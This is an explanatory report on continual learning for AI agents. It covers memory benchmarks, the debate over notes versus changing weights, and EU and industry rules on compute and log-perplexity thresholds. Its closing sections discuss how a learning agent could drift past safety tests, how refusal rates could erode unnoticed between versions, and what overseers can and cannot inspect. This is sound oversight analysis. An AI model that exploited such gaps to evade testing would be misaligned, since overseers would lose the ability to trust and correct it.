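The order of the tasks also matters. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) builds sequences in which an agent can reuse solutions, evidence or workflows from earlier tasks. For example, an agent might write a program that reads dates and later need it to sort invoices. The paper compares these with ordinary sequences, where earlier work may not be useful, and also tests agents on tasks held out of the sequence.

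The memory designs were hard to tell apart on the ordinary sequences, but the controlled ones showed more clearly which designs learned. On ordinary sequences and held-out tasks, memory often improved performance only slightly and sometimes lowered it. A good result on a controlled sequence shows that an agent can reuse experience when it has the opportunity, but everyday work may offer fewer such opportunities.

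### The scores of current systems

These are some of the results from Continual Learning Bench, averaged over the six sequences. Reward is measured relative to GPT-5.4 without memory, and the cost is for one run of all six.

| Memory | Model | Reward | Normalised gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.3% | 25.4% | $30 |
| Claude Code, with compaction | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.0% | 23.9% | $39 |
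| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.5% | 18.2% | $32 |
| Full history in context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 20.1% | $18 |
| Mem0, which extracts and retrieves facts | GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 20.2% | $18 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 4.6% | 8.6% | $63 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 8.0% | 7.8% | $14 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history works better than dedicated memory systems. With GPT-5.4, it fairly clearly beat the notepad and ACE, but Mem0 had the same gain as the full history, and the difference between their rewards was within the margin of error. ACE, which had done well on everyday apps, had the highest reward for fixing bugs but gained almost nothing in the radio sequence. In that sequence, the agent has to keep a running list of transmitters that are often silent.

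*SCLATE* (2026) found more favourable results. It ran ten models through 346 rounds of work spread over 30 simulated workdays, and every memory set-up beat the same harness without memory. But adding a separate memory system to the harness's own lowered the score in 11 of 50 comparisons. *ContinualSkillBench* (2026) also found that working through tasks in sequence generally helped, though the gains varied a lot between models and subjects.

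A newer test with stronger models is harder to interpret. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) has 120 sequences of five professional assignments, and an agent must pass each assignment to reach the next. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the 600 assignments and completed 23.3% of the sequences. Completion rates alone don't show how much of this came from experience and how much from skill the model already had. Feedback and a second submission raised completion by a median of 5.3 percentage points, but part of that gain was improvement on the same assignment.

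### Adapting without losing what still holds

An agent has to adapt to new information and retain old information that is still useful. Asawa and colleagues measured these abilities separately by dividing each sequence of problems into stages, such as poker hands against different opponents. The agent has had no feedback on a new stage when it attempts the first problem, so its gain there shows what it retained from earlier stages, while its gain on the remaining problems shows how well it adapts.

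Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad retained the most but adapted less well. Claude Code and the systems with the full history adapted fastest. ACE and GPT-5.4 with its full history showed almost no gain on first problems. These measurements rest on few cases, since the database sequence has only two first questions, and the agent has nothing to remember before one of them.

Old beliefs caused trouble when the facts changed. Halfway through the database sequence, a migration adds a new column of electronics prices but leaves the old one in place. An agent that uses the old column gets outdated prices without an error message. Asawa and colleagues found that agents often held on to early mistaken beliefs even after feedback that their answers were wrong.

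Agents also made the opposite mistake, reacting to the latest score instead of the long-run trend. In the sales sequence, one agent decided that it had overestimated demand for a bed frame in New York, so it forecast flat sales of about 230 a year. One round later, it decided that it had underestimated demand and forecast that sales would rise from 321 to 580 over five years.

Agents sometimes perform worse with memory than without it. Over 120 hands of poker, Sonnet 4.6 won 115 big blinds (the standard unit of betting) with a notepad and 317 when it played each hand without notes.

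Lessons an agent learns from one kind of task can hurt its performance on another. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) tested this on code repair. Storing lessons separately for each family of tasks raised average performance by 0.063 over a single shared memory and by 0.055 over a memory that never changed, so the shared memory did slightly worse than the unchanging one. Separate memories avoid this interference, but they also prevent lessons from one family from helping with another.

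### Why recalling facts is a weaker test

Older memory benchmarks such as LoCoMo and LongMemEval test a system with questions about a long record of past conversations, for example which city a user moved to. These questions mostly test whether the system has stored a fact and can find it. The survey *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) points out that the system also has to use the fact in its reasoning and do better as a result. An agent could correctly answer that electronics prices are in cents and still fail to divide by 100 when it adds them up.

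Scores on these tests can also rise without any learning. In the survey's own experiment on 100 LongMemEval samples, the model answered 35% correctly using plain search over the full record when it could read 512 tokens of results, and 44% when it could read 2,048, with the same memory in both cases.

Recall tests are still useful for finding out why an agent failed. For example, if the right note never reached the context, better search might help.

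### A test that lasts months

The longest sequence in Continual Learning Bench has 120 problems, and Asawa and colleagues acknowledge that real deployments can last much longer. A test lasting several months would have to measure the same skill before the agent learns it, right afterwards and much later, each time comparing the agent with a copy that lacks the experience. Suppose a bookkeeping agent scores 70% right after learning a company's rules, while the copy scores 50%. If the agent scores 62% on comparable tasks three months later and the copy still scores 50%, the agent has kept 60% of its gain (12 of 20 percentage points).

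The agent with experience and the copy without it would need the same model, tools and computing budget. If the developer released a new model halfway through, both would have to switch together, or the improvement from the new model would look like learning. If the agent learns by updating its weights, the copy would need to keep the original weights.

Researchers should change some rules during the test without warning. They could then count how many mistakes the agent makes before it notices, and check whether correcting those mistakes damages knowledge that is still valid. New kinds of task would show whether the agent had learned more than the answers to earlier ones.

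A simulated clock like SCLATE's can make months pass quickly, which is enough to test whether an agent recognises that a note is old. But the work an agent does in the meantime can also overwrite or crowd out earlier lessons. The survey therefore recommends measuring delay and intervening experience separately. Testing the effect of intervening experience requires a large amount of real or realistic work.

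Such a test could also show whether memory is a scaling regime. The survey hypothesizes a "Memory Scaling Law", in which error falls as a power of whichever resource is scarcest: experience, storage, the amount the agent can read for each task, or the computing it spends on maintaining its memory. In the survey's experiment on LoCoMo, reading four times as much text raised the score by 3.8 points when the whole history was stored, but by only 0.9 points when an eighth of it was stored. This result fits the idea that a shortage of one resource limits the benefit of adding another, but the experiment covered only an eightfold range of storage and tested only recall.

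The approach that did best in Continual Learning Bench would not work over months, because six months of office text would not fit in a million-token context window. The agent would have to compress its history, search it or train on it. None of the systems that Asawa and colleagues tested changed its weights, so their results can't show whether training would work better.

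## Does long work require weights that keep changing?

Some researchers think an agent can't do a whole job well for months unless its weights change with experience. Others expect longer contexts, better notes and frequent new models to be enough. So far the evidence favours notes for facts about a workplace and training for skills that take practice. Nobody has measured how much of an ordinary job depends on such skills.

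### The case for changing the weights

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who writes about AI, argues in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that the most valuable information appears only after a model's release. A model working in a company encounters unwritten rules and half-finished projects, and its typical mistakes become apparent. Patel estimates that 30% to 50% of a leading developer's computing goes to serving users, and the models learn almost nothing from that use.

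He doesn't think a model could keep all this experience in its context, because the KV cache grows with every token. For comparison, he works out how much space the weights of Llama 3 70B offer for each token of training text:

$$\frac{70\times10^{9}\text{ weights}\times16\text{ bits}}{15\times10^{12}\text{ tokens}}\approx0.075\text{ bits per token}$$

The cache takes about 2.6 million bits per token, or 35 million times as much. Patel thinks compression into weights also helps a model generalise, because the model has to keep broad patterns and drop most details. His evidence is an analogy with people who can recall tables of random numbers for years but struggle with abstractions, but this is weak support for a claim about neural networks. Compression can also lose details that matter. TTT-E2E, which compresses text into its weights, could rarely recall a random identifier from earlier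 in a long text.

Patel concedes that weights learn slowly from small amounts of data. The autocomplete model in the code editor Cursor learns from use, but it gets more than 400 million requests a day and practises one task on all of them, predicting which edits users will accept. A week of work at one company provides far less data. Patel hopes that models can learn more from each session through self-distillation, which trains a model to answer without its notes the way it would with them. He also suggests that a model could build a simulation of its workplace and practise there, which he calls "dreaming". He considers this much more speculative, since a workplace is harder to simulate than a game, but thinks it could become another way to scale.

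Richard Sutton and Khurram Javed reject a separate training phase. "All learning is continual," Sutton says in their Sequoia Capital interview. They think the world is too complex to learn in advance. That is a good reason for agents to keep learning, but it doesn't settle whether they should store what they learn in weights or in notes, because notes can change every day too.

Sutton also calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backprop, the resetting method that Dohare and colleagues tested. But their experiments were mainly about loss of plasticity, not forgetting.

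Dan Biderman and Jessy Lin make a more practical case in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*. Their start-up, Engram (unrelated to DeepSeek's lookup table), trains small additions to a model, such as adapters, on one team's documents and conversations. Biderman says retrieval's main weakness is that a model may not search for the right information. Lin gives the example of an employee who hears about a colleague's research and remembers a related project that nobody had asked about. She thinks a model can make such associations only if the knowledge is in its weights.

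Engram's founders say, of their own product, that training can cut the number of tokens a model uses by a factor of up to 100, because the model no longer has to reread the same files. Biderman also says the KV cache for one Wikipedia article can take 80 GB, which seems too high. In Llama 3 70B, a 10,000-token article would take about 3.3 GB, and 80 GB would hold about 244,000 tokens. Biderman accepts that nobody yet knows which knowledge belongs in the weights and which in files.

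A team that shares one set of weights also costs less per person to serve than individuals who each have their own. Chips work efficiently when they apply the same weights to many requests at once. Patel (2026) estimates in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* that a model like DeepSeek-V3 needs more than 2,400 simultaneous requests to use the chips fully. One person with an entirely separate set of weights might get less than a hundredth of that efficiency. Adapters reduce the problem because users still share the main weights.

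### The case for scaling and better notes

If a model learns well enough within a session, it may not need lasting changes to its weights. Patel himself says the leading developers are betting on this. On this view, it matters little that training takes far more examples than a person would need, because billions of sessions benefit from the same training.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, thinks continual learning distracts researchers because it is such an appealing puzzle. *Transformer* quotes him as saying that continued scaling will produce "something indistinguishable from how humans do it, for free". In *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*, he argues that continual learning as Patel describes it "doesn't matter for the trajectory of AI progress that we are on". He expects researchers to solve it eventually, but through a new type of AI.

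Lambert also suggests a cheaper substitute in *What comes next with reinforcement learning*. He writes that a chatbot can come close to continual learning without any change to its weights if it remembers past conversations and corrections. He would rather developers didn't offer true continual learning to the public at all. He compares it to TikTok's feed, which learns a user's interests within minutes, and thinks a more capable system with access to private conversations would be much riskier.

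People often put Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on the same side. In his best-known remark, from August 2025, he said there was some evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems". But that remark is about how hard continual learning is, not whether long work requires it, so he and Patel could both be right.

Zvi Mowshowitz argues that if models stayed at roughly their current level and never gained continual learning, this "would not stop them from having a transformational impact". Patel, in a passage discussed in the comments on *Prosaic Continual Learning*, estimated that less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear if AI progress stopped. Even a loss of 15% or 20% would be an upheaval, so they may partly disagree about what counts as transformational. One reader replies to Patel that firms could specialise a model in stages, first for legal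 work, then for one country's law, then for a particular law firm. This would change the weights, but the model wouldn't have to learn on the job.

### How long would the notes last?

*Prosaic Continual Learning* takes a middle position. After each task, the agent writes detailed documentation to disk, where it can search for it later, and adds short notes that stay permanently in its context. A typical note might be that the company prefers German, or where to find a certain folder. The post assumes a context window of a million tokens, with half reserved for the current task and half free for notes. If each task adds 1,000 tokens of notes and the agent completes ten tasks a day, the space lasts

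$$\frac{500{,}000}{1{,}000\times10}=50\text{ days}$$

The post's writer assumes that by then the developer will have released a better model, which will inherit the notes and compress them. The writer says the numbers are made up and considers them pessimistic, since many notes could just point to a document. At 1,000 tokens a day instead of 10,000, the space would last 500 days.

Compression gives less extra time than the estimate might suggest. If the new model cuts the notes to half their length, they still take up 250,000 tokens, so the remaining space lasts 25 days. The post partly relies on longer context windows to make up the difference. If the agent writes $n$ tokens of notes a day, a new model arrives every $T$ days and each model shrinks the notes by a factor of $c$, their length just before a release eventually settles at

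$$nT\times\frac{c}{c-1}$$

With $c=2$ and $n=10{,}000$, this stays within 500,000 tokens only if a new model arrives at least every 25 days.

Recent releases have come more slowly than that. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and Fable 5.1 on 1 September, and its *Announcements* page dates Fable 5.2 to 9 November. In those gaps of 84 and 69 days, an agent could write 840,000 and 690,000 tokens of notes at the post's rate. With an 84-day gap and notes that shrink by half each time, the agent could write about 300 tokens per task instead of 1,000.

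Keeping notes may be enough for a strong model. In Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026), two Claude models played Pokémon Red for about ten thousand steps while keeping notes. According to Portfolio's *Az emberihez hasonló „álmodással“ kísérletezik az Anthropic az AI-ügynökeinél* (2026), Sonnet 3.7 wrote nearly a million characters in more than 400 files and won one badge, while Fable 5 wrote just over 40,000 characters in ten files and won four. At four characters per token, that is about 250,000 tokens against 10,000. Fable 5, the newer model, recorded strategies, lessons and goals instead of details it could see on the screen. But it is also a better player in other ways, and it probably knew a lot about this old and popular game from pretraining. It wouldn't have that advantage with a company's private procedures.

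The estimate also leaves out the cost of reading the notes. At Fable 5.2's price for cached input, reading 500,000 tokens of notes costs the agent $0.10 per step, or $10 over 100 steps.

The documentation on disk has no comparable limit, but the agent has to find what it needs there. In another of Anthropic's experiments, Claude turned about 350,000 internal documents (420 million tokens) from the software company Stainless into a wiki. IT之家's *Anthropic 研究称 Claude AI 智能体可以靠“做梦”变得更聪明* reports that the score on 25 questions rose from 13% to 48% as the work on the wiki grew from 2 sessions to 128. The score reached 61% with both the wiki and a search tool. So an agent with plenty of storage could still fail because it can't find or combine what it has stored.

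### Retraining on what users did

Developers could also train each new model on records of its predecessors' work. Lambert expected frequent releases during long reinforcement-learning runs to look much like continual learning. This differs from learning on the job because the updates come in separate phases. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* says, "When users are talking to the model, it isn't learning."

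*Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining* argues that even monthly retraining would improve only a model's *world model*, its general understanding of how things work. It wouldn't give the model a lasting *world state*, a record of what has happened and how things stand now. For example, retraining on thousands of accounting sessions could make a model better at handling late invoices, but it wouldn't record that a particular customer paid yesterday. This is a strong objection to relying on retraining alone, but a weaker one to combining retraining with notes, because a note can record the payment.

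*Prosaic Continual Learning* suggests that the distinction would disappear if new models arrived a day or an hour apart. Patel's picture of late 2027 is fairly close to this. In it, an agent works with someone for a week, the person gives it a thumbs up or thumbs down, and if the week went well, the base model learns from the session. But a single rating for a whole week is crude, and the model could learn mistakes from a session the person approved.

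Access to the data may be a bigger obstacle. Businesses have some of the most useful records of long work, and many don't want to share them. In June 2026 Anthropic said it would keep customers' data from its Mythos and Fable models for 30 days to detect cyberattacks. Customers objected, even though the company promised not to train on the data. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that in November the company began letting business customers store the data on their own cloud services instead. Notes avoid this problem because a firm can keep them private and still give them to the next model.

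### Can a skill be written down?

Patel's main argument against notes uses the example of learning the saxophone. A student tries the instrument for the first time, fails, and writes notes on what went wrong to help the next student, who has also never played. Patel doesn't believe any amount of writing would let a later student play well on the first attempt.

A commenter under *Prosaic Continual Learning* similarly argues that a model can learn the rules of chess from its context, but not how to play like the best human players. The post's writer replies that Claude can learn an invented game from its rules and a few examples, and would play better with notes on its mistakes. Both could be right, since playing passably is much easier than playing at the highest level.

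*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* offers a possible explanation for such a limit, which is that learning from context probably recombines concepts the model already has, while training could form new ones. In the discussion below *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, the post's writer goes further and argues that no amount of context will lead a model to the right idea if that idea lies far outside the range the model can consider.

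The MemoPilot experiments, some of the best evidence on notes, show that notes can convey more than the saxophone example suggests. The trained writer's advice helped a rock-paper-scissors player much more than an exact description of the opponent's strategy did. But rock-paper-scissors takes little skill, and nobody has shown a comparable result for a skill that takes a person years to master.

*Prosaic Continual Learning* points out that an agent can save tools it has built as well as advice. An agent that had to play chess, for example, could write a chess program, improve it over many sessions and use it in later ones. This works for skills that a program can carry out, but not for skills like judging when a client is about to lose patience.

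Weights have less of an advantage for facts. Researchers at Georgia Tech trained models on invented events set between 2030 and 2035, using articles, questions and answers that another model had written. *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»* reports that their method, Synapse, raised Llama 3.1's accuracy to 73.7%, compared with 63.3% for one of the best alternatives. The gain was especially large on questions that required connecting several events. But the trained models sometimes got exact figures wrong, such as a hurricane's wind speed, and searching a database worked better for those. So an agent that learned by changing its weights would still need records outside them.

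### Does short practice prepare a model for long work?

The bet on scaling also depends on whether training on many short tasks prepares a model for months of unfamiliar work. As an extreme test, Patel asks whether a model trained this way, placed in Texas politics in 1948, could judge how to win Lyndon Johnson's Senate race better than Johnson himself could.

Patel sees a hint of a limit in Amodei's answer to his question about why models get worse with long contexts. Amodei said this can happen when a developer trains a model on short contexts and then serves it with long ones. Patel admits he may be reading too much into the remark.

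The experimental evidence is mixed. Web agents that Shen and colleagues trained on very short attempts often stopped too early, but the model that Wu and colleagues trained to work from summaries kept improving over far more reasoning than it had practised in one round. The time horizons METR measures also kept growing, although Lambert estimated in 2025 that training attempts were still fairly short. Developers may have lengthened the attempts since, so this growth doesn't clearly show that short practice was enough.

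In software and mathematics, practice on short tasks seems to carry over to much longer work if the harness divides that work into manageable pieces. This is weaker evidence about running a business, where feedback may take months and the agent can't check each piece with a test.

### Was continual learning solved in 2026?

On the podcast No Priors in December 2025, Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas predicted that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. According to gu-log's *Anthropic Researcher's Bold 2026 Prediction* (2026), some Google DeepMind researchers also expected 2026 to be the decisive year.

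Memory products did improve. In August, Anthropic let Claude carry memories between ordinary chats and Cowork, its agent for office tasks (Bonifacic, 2026, *Claude's memory now works across both chats and Cowork sessions*). Anthropic also found clear gains from experience in its November study. On the database questions from Continual Learning Bench, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.838 with memory and 0.655 without it. The difference is about 53% of the largest possible gain.

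But the memory in that study consists of session logs, notes, wikis and text that the harness puts into the context. Patel and Anthropic both use the word "dreaming", but Patel means training the weights, while Anthropic means a review between sessions in which Claude corrects and reorganises its files.

Learning by changing the weights remained limited to narrow products such as Cursor's autocomplete, start-ups such as Engram, and research. In a November preprint, a model with 27 billion weights that edited its own weights gained at most 6.6 percentage points on mathematics problems. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) found no independent replication. By the start of December, no leading developer had announced a general-purpose model whose weights change as each customer uses it.

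Douglas's prediction was wrong if "solved" means learning in the weights, and partly right if good external memory counts. Even then, "solved" is too strong, because Anthropic's own study lists deciding when to write a memory, keeping memories up to date and stopping errors from building up as remaining challenges.

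## What do these changes mean for regulation and safety testing?

Lawmakers wrote the first rules for advanced AI when developers improved models mainly by pretraining larger ones. The EU's rules still rely heavily on how much computing went into training, which is a poor guide to what an agent can do with longer reasoning or months of saved notes. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed limits based on log-perplexity, which would account for improvements in pretraining but not for what developers add afterwards. An agent that keeps learning may also stop behaving like the one safety testers evaluated.

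### Why regulators chose training compute

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, February 2025) explains why rules based on training compute suited the pretraining years. A large pretraining run takes scarce chips and a lot of electricity, so a government can find out who is preparing one. Scaling laws roughly predict how capable the model will be. Few companies can afford such runs, so the rules don't apply to most developers and users.

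Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as posing "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. The European Commission's *Article 51* page still lists that threshold in the law as of 27 July 2026. The provider, usually the developer, must notify the Commission within two weeks, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. It can argue that its model is an exception.

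Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Amendments in July gave companies more time to prepare for the rules on high-risk AI systems, but Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains that the amendments didn't delay the duties for general-purpose models.

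The threshold dates from 2023. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably exceed it within months and that the Commission had not committed to changing it (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) had already recommended regular reviews in a study for the Commission's research centre (*Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*).

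Raising the threshold could exclude important models. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set its threshold at $10^{26}$ operations. Anthropic says that most of its 2026 models, including some at the frontier, took fewer.

### Gains that don't count as training

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), providers should, as a general rule, count all the computing that contributed to a model's abilities, including reinforcement learning and the generation of private synthetic data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the computing used to generate all 100 counts.

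Later training can still improve a model greatly while adding little to its total training compute. By the usual $6ND$ formula, pretraining Llama 3 70B on 15 trillion tokens took about $6.3\times10^{24}$ operations. If Meta had added reinforcement learning equal to 3.75% of pretraining compute, the same proportion as for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the total would have risen only to about $6.5\times10^{24}$, well below the threshold.

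The guidelines also leave out the compute used to train a larger "parent" model when a smaller model learns from its outputs. The European Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy" for capabilities but considers it the most suitable measure for now because developers can estimate it easily.

The training-compute total covers only work done before deployment, so it excludes compute used to answer queries and notes an agent writes while in use. The harness that sharply raised GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score, for example, added nothing to its training compute. Caputo warned of this gap when reasoning models were new. He also pointed out that the Act's rules for frontier AI apply to "models", although agents and other systems built on them may come to pose more risk.

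The law still lets the Commission designate a model as posing systemic risk whatever its training compute, and under the Commission's guidance on agents, autonomy and tool use can be decisive (European Commission). But officials first have to notice the model. Caputo expected the compute threshold to matter more in practice than the word "presumed" suggests, because it gives an office with limited staff a clear cutoff. An internal Commission note from early 2026 fits that expectation. It prioritized reviewing the threshold that year and postponed work on the criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

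The think tank CERRE objects to the threshold for a different reason. Its 2025 paper, *AI Act and Tech Neutrality*, criticises one-dimensional compute thresholds for departing from the Act's original approach of regulating AI by its use, whatever the technology.

Caputo proposed that governments require more transparency, build up their own expertise, and monitor data, test-time compute and new algorithms as well as training runs. He based this partly on signs that progress from pretraining was stalling, which look less convincing after the falls in loss in 2026. But his argument holds even if pretraining keeps improving models, because a large part of a model's ability now comes from outside pretraining.

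### Who is responsible for a modified model?

The Commission treats a company that adapts another developer's model as the provider of a new model only if the change is significant. As a rough test, the modification must use more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3 70B, that means training all the weights on about 5 trillion more tokens, which equals six months of text from nearly 400,000 office workers at the rate Epoch AI estimates.

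The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes this high threshold as deliberate, meant to let most companies fine-tune models without taking on a provider's duties. That seems sensible for ordinary fine-tuning, but compute is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed. For example, GPT-6 Astra raised a small model's mathematics score about sixfold by editing a tiny fraction of that model's weights.

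Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) propose a possible alternative in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, published by the Commission's research centre. They suggest judging a modification by how the model's behaviour changes. The framework compares either overall capability profiles or answers to individual questions, though compute and data could be used instead. The choice between profiles and individual answers matters because two versions could each get 80 out of 100 questions right even though up to 40 answers had changed from right to wrong or the reverse.

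The one-third test applies only when someone other than the original developer modifies the model. If the original developer keeps training its model after release, the Commission regards it as the same model and expects the developer to assess its risks continuously. In principle, this approach suits a model that learns every day. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's service, responsibility may depend on who controls the weights.

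Notes can change how a company uses a model without changing the model itself. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that a new use can move a system into a stricter risk category, and that this is especially hard to judge for agents because their intended purpose is less clear. For example, an office assistant that starts by sorting invoices might pick up other tasks over some months and begin ranking job applicants, without anyone having decided to deploy a hiring system.

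### A common limit on log-perplexity

In the November post that published OpenAI's pretraining losses, Pachocki proposed that developers agree on a series of common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". They would not cross the first limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes out for signs of misbehaviour.

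OpenAI's post predicts new transformative abilities when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, without claiming to know which ones. Pachocki also expects that by then, current methods of auditing a model's alignment will work less well and models will more often recognise when they are being tested. He wants developers to agree beforehand on how to evaluate such models and challenge each one's safety case, the argument and evidence that it is safe to use. If progress continues at the recent pace estimated by METR, OpenAI's models could reach the 0.68 to 0.70 range within months.

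Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backed the idea. But Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* notes that Pachocki didn't specify the first limit, a starting date or the other measurements.

The main advantage of limiting loss rather than compute is that loss reflects improvements in data and methods. If researchers halve the compute needed to reach a given loss, a fixed compute limit allows a better model than before, while a fixed loss limit doesn't. For this reason, a METR staff member quoted by Mowshowitz considers perplexity much better than compute alone, though not necessarily the right metric.

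The most serious objection is that log-perplexity leaves out everything developers do after pretraining. If developers had agreed in 2025 not to go below a log-perplexity of 0.89, GPT-4.5 would have broken the limit and o3 would not, although o3 scored 12 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index, as Anthropic calculates it. Mowshowitz thinks the metric misses at least half of what matters but still considers it highly useful. Pachocki acknowledges the omission, which is presumably why he asks for other measurements too.

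Companies also use different tokenizers and training data. The tokenizer problem has a fairly simple solution, which is to divide the total error by the number of characters instead of tokens. Here are two hypothetical models reading the same 1,000 characters:

| Model | Tokens | Loss per token | Total loss | Loss per character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 250 | 0.80 | 200 | 0.200 |
| B | 200 | 0.95 | 190 | 0.190 |

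Model A looks better per token, but B predicts the text better.

Differences in data are harder to correct for. OpenAI measured its losses on its own private code, which other companies can't use. A neutral body could keep a secret test set, but it would have to cover many kinds of writing. Otherwise, a developer that trained heavily on code would do well on a test of code, though it might do badly on legal text. Mowshowitz would at first accept figures that can't be compared between companies, since the trend within each company is informative. Such figures would help outsiders judge the pace of progress, but they wouldn't be enough to set a common limit.

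It is also unclear where the limit should be. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, responded that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. So a limit would be an agreed place to stop and check, and developers couldn't assume that everything above it was safe.

### Testing an agent that keeps learning

Developers do much of their safety work after training a model's abilities and before releasing it. That work is less effective if the model keeps changing after release. Cursor has updated the weights of its coding model, Composer, as often as every five hours, using data from users' sessions. At that rate, the model would be updated 67 times during a two-week evaluation.

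If each customer's agent also learns separately, there are many versions at once. Suppose a thousand agents out of a million are dangerous. Testers who examined 3,000 agents chosen at random would still have about a 5% chance of missing every dangerous one, so finding none can't rule out that many.

Small changes can also escape notice if testers compare each version only with the last. Suppose a model refuses harmful requests 99% of the time and each update lowers this by 0.1 percentage points. A test with 1,000 requests has a standard error of about 0.3 points, so no single drop would stand out. After 100 updates, the model would refuse only 89% of the time. Testers can catch the decline by comparing every version with the original.

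It may be possible to decide when to test a model by measuring how far its answers have moved. In Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments, this distance was a good guide to how much a model had forgotten. But the experiments measured lost abilities, and a model could become less honest or cautious without losing any.

Experiments on agents that keep notes show that memory can change behaviour considerably while the weights stay fixed. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, played poker worse with a notepad than without one. But these experiments give little idea of how months of notes would affect an agent's willingness to follow safety rules.

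Testers need to examine the whole agent, including its memory, tools and harness. They should test a copy and discard it afterwards, because the test may leave notes in the agent's memory. Testing a copy of an agent already in use raises a privacy problem, because its notes may contain a customer's confidential information. Testers also need to try several computing budgets, since an agent that fails a dangerous task at $300 may complete it at $1,000.

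The Commission's guidelines suggest combining ongoing checks with more thorough ones at regular intervals and before key decisions. For an agent that learns, those decisions might include giving it access to a new set of accounts or merging what many copies have learned into one model.

### What an overseer can read

How easily an overseer can inspect what an agent has learned depends on where the agent stores it:

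| Form of memory | What an overseer can read | How to test its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Context window | All the text, as long as the session or a log of it exists | Run the agent without that text |
| Notes and databases | Every entry | Run the agent with an empty store |
| Saved KV cache | Only numbers, unless someone kept the original text | Run the agent without the cache |
| Adapter | Only numbers | Switch the adapter off |
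| Main weights | Only numbers | Compare with an earlier version |

Notes are the easiest to check, but they may be incomplete or wrong. In the poker experiments by Cai and colleagues, the writer model altered the record of an opponent's move while copying it. Their rock-paper-scissors results also showed that reading a note doesn't reveal how much it will affect the agent.

Overseers can also have too much to read. The notes that one Claude model wrote while playing Pokémon would take a person about twelve hours to read. With thousands of agents, overseers would have to rely on software, probably including other models, to find the entries that matter.

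Overseers can't read changes to weights, so they have to infer them from behaviour. Behaviour can be misleading. O'Neill and colleagues' models, for example, often kept traces of facts they seemed to have forgotten. Developers could make these changes easier to audit by keeping the training text and a copy of the weights from before each update. The text would show what the model had been exposed to, though not what it had learned.

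The same differences affect the deletion of personal data, which people in the EU can often demand under data-protection law. A company can delete a note, but it also has to find any later notes based on it. Removing data from the main weights is much harder and may require retraining from an earlier version. Under the Commission's guidelines, providers of models released before August 2025 don't have to retrain them or make them unlearn data where this is impossible or disproportionately burdensome. The guidelines cover only the AI Act, so any duty to delete data under other laws still applies.
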